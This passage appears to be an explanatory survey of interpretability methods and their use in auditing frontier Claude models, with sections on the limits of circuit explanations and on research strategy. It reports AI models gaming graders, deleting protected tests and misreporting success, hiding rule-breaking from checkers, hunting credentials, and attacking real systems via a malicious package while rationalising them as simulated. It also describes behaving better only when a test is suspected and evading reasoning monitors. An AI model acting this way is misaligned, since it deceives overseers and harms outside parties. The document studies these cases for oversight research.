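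This may be why the same kinds of tools do better on planted behaviours. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. When a behaviour has an ordinary cause, such as the name of a function's input, the cause is already in the prompt alongside many things that have no effect, and a list of active concepts doesn't show which one is the cause.

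The study excluded tools that intervene in the model, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the very experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and steering or activation patching would come close to that. The result therefore doesn't count against intervention tools. It also comes from cases where anyone with access to the model could test the edit directly. Interpretability would be most valuable where no such test exists, for example in finding out whether a model acted differently because it silently suspected it was being tested.

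Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the missing causal links. Current tools may fail to extract the links from the activations, in which case better training could help. Or the activations alone may not contain enough information, so auditors would need to examine the weights or trace circuits. Attribution graphs trace connections between features, but the study didn't include them.

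## Interpretability in investigations of frontier models

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this situation, but Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, never did. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) examines whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Before the model had written anything, its activations contained patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers turned off these and similar patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

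Finding the patterns showed that a concept was present in the model, and turning them off gave evidence that the concept influenced the model's behaviour. Neither step shows that suspicion was the whole cause of the good behaviour, and turning off the patterns may have had other effects. Anthropic built the model, the test and the tool, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because they don't have Sonnet 4.5's weights.

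### The Jacobian lens

The researchers found these patterns with the Jacobian lens, a method published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For any activation, the lens ranks the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

A small change to the residual stream at one layer and position affects the final layer at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these effects, treating them as linear. On a single prompt, it partly reflects how the model happens to be using a concept there. The researchers therefore averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts. With h_ℓ,t for the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the averaged matrix is

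J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, a rescaling and the matrix W_U:

word scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens leaves out J_ℓ, so it assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer. It often gives unreadable results in earlier layers.

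Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Partway through the layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". This is evidence that the model used the concept to reach its answer.

In a larger experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the lens directions for two items put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. The researchers also split each concept's full representation into the part the lens can read and the remainder. Swapping the readable part worked in 59 per cent of trials and swapping the remainder in 5 per cent, although the readable part accounted for only 6 to 7 per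 cent of the representation's variance.

Each of the lens's directions stands for a single token, so the basic method misses concepts that take several tokens to write. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mainly show the next token. The part of an activation that the lens can read accounts for at most 10 per cent of the activation's variance, and most of the model's features lie outside that part.

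Some information that the lens doesn't show still affects the output. In one test, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the language was French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model may be using information even when an auditor finds no suspicious words with the lens.

A word can also appear without any intention behind it. When the researchers told the model to ignore a subject while copying an unrelated sentence, the subject showed up more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. This makes it harder to interpret a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. Anthropic reports that "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. The concept could have been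 part of a plan or just an accurate description of what the model was doing.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A list of words leaves a lot to the reader's interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that writes whole sentences. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error,

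‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructed activation. An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers, but this method needs only activations, apart from an initial stage in which both networks learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true. The two networks could, for example, learn a code in which the wording carries hidden information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the exact wording carried little hidden information. The test can't rule out a code made of false statements, though, because paraphrasing preserves their meaning.

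The researchers compared the descriptions with the text the model had been processing. False statements were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. Claims about the text's general subject were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. This method can't check claims about what the model believed, because there is no text to compare them with.

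When measuring whether a model suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the measurement changed when it should. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often in tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. The descriptions flagged only two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

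The descriptions were most useful when they led researchers to other kinds of evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. These examples may well have caused the problem, though retraining the model without them would be a stronger test.

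In another case, a deliberately faulty tool gave Opus 4.6 492 as the answer to a sum that equals 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only as the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

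Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether a described concept affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. This produced more odd answers than a random change of the same kind did. The model's representation of the reward therefore influenced its choice. These results are more encouraging than the controlled tests on Gemma and Qwen, where the same kind of tool did not help predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

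### Suspicion of tests in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners but did not release it to the public, largely because of its hacking skills. A section of the model's *System Card* (2026) examines the internals of several early versions. The researchers removed tests that openly mentioned evaluation, then used a verbalizer to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They found no such signs in 83.0 per cent of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent. In the remaining 7.6 per cent, the model showed awareness of a test, and in most of these turns it did not say so.

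In real coding sessions at Anthropic, only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3 per cent) showed this awareness. Some of the difference may be because the tests put the model in far more dramatic situations than ordinary programming does. A probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

To test whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour, the researchers took three directions associated with being tested or observed and subtracted them from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly, and overall misbehaviour stayed below that of two earlier, unmodified Claude models. Subtracting random directions had smaller effects. Awareness of testing therefore seems to have influenced the model's behaviour, but it does not account for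 most of its good conduct.

The evidence about graders is weaker. In one training task, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The verbalizer described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In another task, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and didn't mention this when it reported success. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10 per cent of the tokens, although the model never wrote about grading.

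The instructions for the second task had mentioned a reward for passing tests, so it's unsurprising that the model represented grading. A sparse autoencoder yielded features for breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden awareness affected the model's actions in either case, so the evidence shows only that the concept was probably present.

The card's study of reckless actions shows why such a test matters. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched another program's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Suppressing this feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model then often refused to continue. An auditor could not have predicted the effect of strengthening the feature from its label.

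Directions for some emotions also had unexpected effects. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. The researchers had trouble linking the changes caused by training to particular internal mechanisms. In some cases, they had more success searching the training data, where they found examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

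### Unspoken awareness of graders in Claude Mythos 5

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 followed up on the question of graders with a larger study, using a version of the model that differed from the final one. The researchers used natural-language autoencoders to describe 50 random tokens in each coding transcript from training. Some descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed, while others concerned how to satisfy or exploit it. Both kinds were more common in training tasks where the model could gain reward by exploiting another model that acted as the grader, and the second kind occurred almost only in those tasks.

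This awareness was almost always unspoken and increased over training. Results from probes built from pairs of contrasting prompts broadly matched the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders again failed to find the concept, which Anthropic attributes either to missing features or to an inadequate way of interpreting them.

The researchers then subtracted directions for grader awareness from the model's activations. The model became less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. It also earned less reward for behaviour on these tasks. The subtraction mostly changed how the model presented its work, with little apparent change in how it solved the problems.

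The researchers found little sign of grader awareness in real coding sessions. When they edited some training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits of presentation became less common. But grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must also have encouraged the habits. This evidence is unusually complete because it shows that the concept was present and influenced the model's behaviour, but was not the only cause.

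The results for awareness of being tested were less clear. The researchers measured it with probes, with natural-language autoencoders and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods found high levels in the automated audits, but they agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed it. For tests based on real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those for real use, while the other two methods gave markedly higher scores for the tests than for real use. An auditor would therefore have judged these tests realistic using the probes, but not using either of the other methods.

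Subtracting three directions associated with testing also gave mixed results. When one derived from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed was subtracted, the model voiced less suspicion of being tested and showed more misaligned behaviour. It became more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify and to bypass steps that required approval. It often identified a problem in its written reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of testing may affect whether the model acts on its concerns more than whether it notices them.

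But some meaningless directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had comparable effects on misaligned behaviour. The other two testing directions had smaller and less consistent effects. The causal evidence is therefore weaker for Mythos 5 than for Mythos Preview, although the researchers also intervened less strongly on Mythos 5.

### The inquiry into Claude's cyber incidents

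In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

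Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. In its first report, Anthropic assumed the model believed this. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own account.

The researchers looked in the model's activations for unstated doubt about what it wrote. During 234 actions, the model explicitly described its environment as simulated. In 44 of these (19 per cent), natural-language autoencoders gave a signal that the environment was real, although the nearby text did not say so. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6 per cent of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar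 control sentences.

Anthropic considers these results weak evidence of hidden doubt, and inconclusive on their own. The autoencoders' output can include made-up details, and the difference on the template lens is small. Neither measurement shows that the doubt, if present, influenced the model's actions.

The researchers also asked the model about its situation at various points in the transcript. In 2,430 answers, the model called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. Natural-language autoencoders gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 103 of these (4 per cent). One description read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this might simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

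Experiments that used only the model's inputs and outputs revealed more about what influenced it. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1 per cent of its actions. The earlier context had evidently changed how the model interpreted the same information.

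The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package and let it continue from there. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. When the transcript explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, the model stopped uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of these continuations it looked for a simulated alternative.

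Mythos 5 could therefore acknowledge that its target might be real and carry on. This makes it less likely that a mistaken belief was the whole cause of the incident, and it limits how much even a reliable tool for reading beliefs could have explained. A tendency to continue with a plan already under way may also have contributed. A reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier.

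The model's belief about whether its target was real seemed to matter more in another of the incidents, in which an unreleased research model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed this moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. This rose to 100 per cent when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real, and fell to zero when it began with a statement that the target was simulated. Using the internal tools, the researchers found no sign in the original reasoning that the model had privately believed the environment was real while claiming otherwise.

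Anthropic also searched the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, built the models and many of the tools, and often used other Claude models to grade the results. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents with access to staff and further transcripts. Outsiders can try natural-language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens on open models, but that would not confirm the results these methods gave on Claude.

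### Written reasoning that is harder to read

Auditors need interpretability tools partly because a model's written reasoning can be unclear or incomplete. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's reasoning is somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contains more jargon. It can also leave out information that seems to be present internally. In the study of graders, an automated monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts than the natural-language autoencoders did.

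Clear reasoning can also be wrong. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact. The monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because they also accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated, but they caught the other incidents Anthropic tested.

These problems increase the demand for tools that don't depend on a model's account of itself, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to replace that account. In the incident inquiry, the researchers had more experience interpreting the models' written reasoning and answers to questions than interpretability results, so they still trusted the reasoning and answers more.

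## Why explained parts do not add up to an explained whole

Interpretability tools helped Anthropic answer specific questions about its frontier models, such as whether a model represented its situation as a possible test. Explaining a whole model this way is possible in principle but hard in practice, because an explanation of one part can pass the usual checks and still be wrong or incomplete, and small gaps grow when researchers combine explanations.

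### Two explanations for one behaviour

A network with four neurons is enough to show the problem. It has two inputs, a and b, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its neurons are

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), g₁ = ReLU(a − b), g₂ = ReLU(b − a)

The network calculates h₁ − 2h₂ + g₁ + g₂ and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| Inputs | h₁ − 2h₂ | g₁ + g₂ | Total | Output |
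|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two h neurons alone give the right output for every input, and so do the two g neurons. Each pair needs both of its neurons to do this. The h pair counts the inputs that are 1 and cancels the count if both are, while the g pair checks whether one input is larger than the other. A researcher who found either pair would have a perfectly faithful and minimal circuit but miss half of the computation.

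If fine-tuning switched off h₂, the network would wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1, and a researcher who had explained the network by the g pair alone would not expect this. Removing the g pair from the full network would have revealed the second mechanism, but more data would not, because the table already covers every possible input. Larger circuits, such as the indirect-object circuit, have too many combinations of components to test them all.

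Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations can determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the answers to many common questions in interpretability are not identifiable. It cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who studied toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

The paper distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. Probes and sparse autoencoders suffer mainly from underspecification, where many different models fit the same data. Researchers can reduce it by limiting which explanations they allow, for example by preferring simpler ones. Ablation and circuit discovery suffer mainly from overdetermination, where several mechanisms can each produce the behaviour on their own, as in the four-neuron network. Preferring simpler explanations helps little there because the mechanisms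 are all real, so researchers need more targeted interventions.

### Interventions that open an unused path

An intervention can also produce an effect through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for a form of activation patching that copies only the part of an activation lying along one direction. If x is the original activation, s is the activation from the other prompt and d is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

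x′ = x + (d · (s − x)) d

Suppose that an activation has two entries. The first is 0 for one order of names and 2 for the other, but no later layer reads it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 for both orders. The activations for the two prompts are then x = (0, 0) and s = (2, 0). Copying the whole of s into the first prompt changes nothing that later layers read. But if a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction, d = (1, 1)/√2, the result is

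x′ = (0, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The output changes because the second entry is now 1, a value it never has on either prompt. That entry doesn't track the order of names, and the entry that does has no effect on the output. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents the order with the diagonal direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer changed it by only 8 per cent. Checking for unusually large edits would not expose the problem, because an edit along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations.

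*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that such effects may be meaningful. In one of Makelov and colleagues' own results, a direction they considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same site. A large gap between the two measurements is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that an explanation is false.

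### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis tested so many points in the scan that some seemed to respond by chance, and it did not correct for this.

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights were random. It tested whether the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews were related to the sentiment of each sentence. Many components showed a nominally significant correlation. In 600 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, for example, chance alone would produce about 30 such correlations. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove these false results.

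A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the correction would not solve the problem in this case. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still carry information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn which words are positive. Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers and found features that look interpretable. Even methods that match a network's internal values to an algorithm's steps, and test the match by intervention, have produced explanations of random networks.

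The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and counting only results that exceed those from the copy. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made many others look much less impressive. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained version of the model, depending on what they want to rule out.

Several findings about language models and Othello-GPT would easily pass this test. The nonlinear Othello probes did far better on the trained model than on a random one. Replacing "Texas" features with "California" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "Sacramento", a specific result that is unlikely to happen by accident. But the paper calls the comparison a low bar, because an explanation can be specific to the trained model and still be only one of several that fit.

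### The cost of finding the right circuit

A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, so nobody can find its smallest circuit by trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a more efficient search could avoid checking every subset. In one problem they study, the task is to find a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same output as the full MLP on a single input.

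Many versions of this problem have been proved NP-hard. No known algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem without its running time growing faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, and many versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is acceptable.

These are worst-case results for MLPs, and trained networks may be easier to search. Automated methods find circuits in models such as GPT-2 small, but better circuits may exist. Adolfi and colleagues also found that the difficulty depends on whether a circuit must match the model on a known set of inputs or on every input. A full audit would need circuits that match on every input, but most published circuits meet only the weaker standard.

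Some less ambitious searches are quick. For example, a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. This takes at most one test per neuron, and the last set that preserved the output is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. It gives the researcher a way to break the behaviour, but it may contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

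### From one token to thousands

Gaps in separate explanations accumulate when a behaviour takes many steps. Suppose that a chain of reasoning has 20 steps and researchers can explain each one correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of explaining the whole chain correctly is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

To explain the whole chain correctly 90 per cent of the time, they would need to be right about each step 99.5 per cent of the time. For a chain of 1,000 steps, the figure is 99.99 per cent.

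Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The whole chain could be right 90 per cent of the time if the explanations all fail on the same difficult cases, but it might never be right if they fail on different ones. The reliability of the individual explanations therefore doesn't determine the reliability of the combined explanation, which researchers would have to test separately.

Most circuit research explains the choice of one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a circuit might explain why the model gave "Wait" a probability of 30 per cent, but not why the software drew it. If "Wait" leads the model to recheck its work, the final answer may depend on that draw. Twenty points with two plausible continuations each would give more than a million possible texts.

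Researchers can usefully intervene on the written text, as Bogdan and colleagues did with maths problems. But earlier steps can also affect later ones through attention heads, which can read values that the model computed at earlier positions and never put into words. An explanation of a long answer would have to cover both the text and these values.

### Showing that nothing else is at work

One good experiment can show that a mechanism exists. Ruling out other mechanisms for the same behaviour is harder because it requires a claim about the whole model and every relevant input.

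Ordinary testing gives only limited evidence that a model lacks a behaviour. If a behaviour doesn't appear on any of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind. But such a test would miss a behaviour triggered by a secret phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. An auditor can't try every phrase either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ phrases of five tokens.

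Access to a model's internals should help, because the weights that detect the phrase must be there even when nobody has used it. But probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs work with activations on particular prompts, where the mechanism may be inactive. If so, an auditor would have to recognise it from the weights alone. Methods that split the weights into parts are a step towards this, but researchers still interpret those parts largely by looking at inputs that activate them. Compact proofs can cover every input, but their guarantees have often been weak even for tiny networks.

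### Arguments over full reverse engineering

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prominent case for optimism in his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", which set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He argued that developers can't easily find or rule out dangers such as deception from a model's behaviour, since a deceptive model would try to hide them. A scan of the model's internals could provide a check that doesn't rely on its behaviour. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he expected such an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

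Detecting most problems is a more modest aim than explaining everything, and it doesn't require researchers to rule out every other mechanism. Interpretability tools found unspoken grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which is evidence that they can find problems a model doesn't mention. But several white-box tools added little or nothing in the AuditBench and CHIVE results, which is reason to doubt that detection is already reliable.

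Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has become more pessimistic about complete understanding. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarised his view as that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Nanda, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, says that models are too complex and messy for researchers to offer the robust guarantees that some people want.

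Nanda instead sees interpretability as one layer of protection among several. If two checks each miss 30 per cent of problems and their failures are independent, together they miss only 9 per cent. The benefit shrinks if both checks tend to miss the same problems. A probe that reads activations and a monitor that reads written reasoning may well fail in different ways, but researchers would have to measure the overlap to know how much protection using both adds.

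Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in the AI Frontiers essay, argue that the bottom-up approach is probably a mistake. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress a leading model's behaviour into a paragraph, since its weights take up terabytes. If that were possible, they suggest, developers could have built a far smaller model. Any summary short enough for a person to grasp would also leave out rare cases, which carry many of the risks.

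The argument about compression counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, since most of the weights may be irrelevant to that behaviour. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because the published indirect-object circuit failed to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors, the kind of detail Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind.

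Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing part of how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, and the components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from such research "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh given the later work on frontier models.

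They recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthening or suppressing those patterns. These methods often take less work than tracing circuits and have proved useful, but they can't rule out other mechanisms either. Deception probes read patterns of this kind, and many failed on lies unlike those in their training data.

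Cammarata thinks most neurons are already readable, and he draws the opposite conclusion about working from the bottom up. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, and expects AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale that people could not. Readable neurons and AI agents would give researchers better parts and far more labour, but would not by themselves rule out other mechanisms.

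*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) sets out eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals, based on what regulators would need. In outline, experts in a field such as medicine define what counts as safe, and technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. The auditors then translate their findings into the experts' terms and estimate how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. If they correct a fault, they check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

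According to the paper, current methods fail on two of these requirements: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully with a measured level of coverage. The work on identifiability suggests that validation is a serious problem too. Even a perfectly faithful circuit can be only one of several that produce the behaviour, and a coverage estimate that ignored the others would mislead a regulator.

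### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

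The team gave two broad reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, and progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing. It listed several remaining obstacles, including superposition, especially across layers, and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. Models also compensate for ablated parts, which makes interventions harder to interpret. Random sampling, long conversations and tool use add complexity. Models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace frontier models.

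*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example of the new approach. In Anthropic's existing safety tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The example supports the claim that researchers can do useful work without understanding most of a model. But as the DeepMind team acknowledges, it is hard to verify that such a change comes from the model being less aware of testing and not from side effects of the intervention.

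The team said it could not rule out that full reverse engineering would work with more time and investment. It called the approach "one bet among several" and argued that researchers should judge it by the same practical results as other approaches. That standard has risks too, because, as the team warned, a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit plans to lie and then miss real strategic deception.

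Critics of the new strategy worried more about what it would discourage. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that demanding a clear route to practical benefit steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers always compare interpretability with simpler methods on a practical task, the work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model.

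Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. For most of its history, its interpretability team had aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is focusing on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research into how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

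One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes the need for tools that read activations more urgent, even if those tools are incomplete.

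Another reason is the growing number of real incidents that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context influenced its decision. Interpretability tools can help answer both questions, but in the inquiry into Claude's cyber incidents, editing the transcript and rerunning the model showed more clearly which parts of the context mattered.
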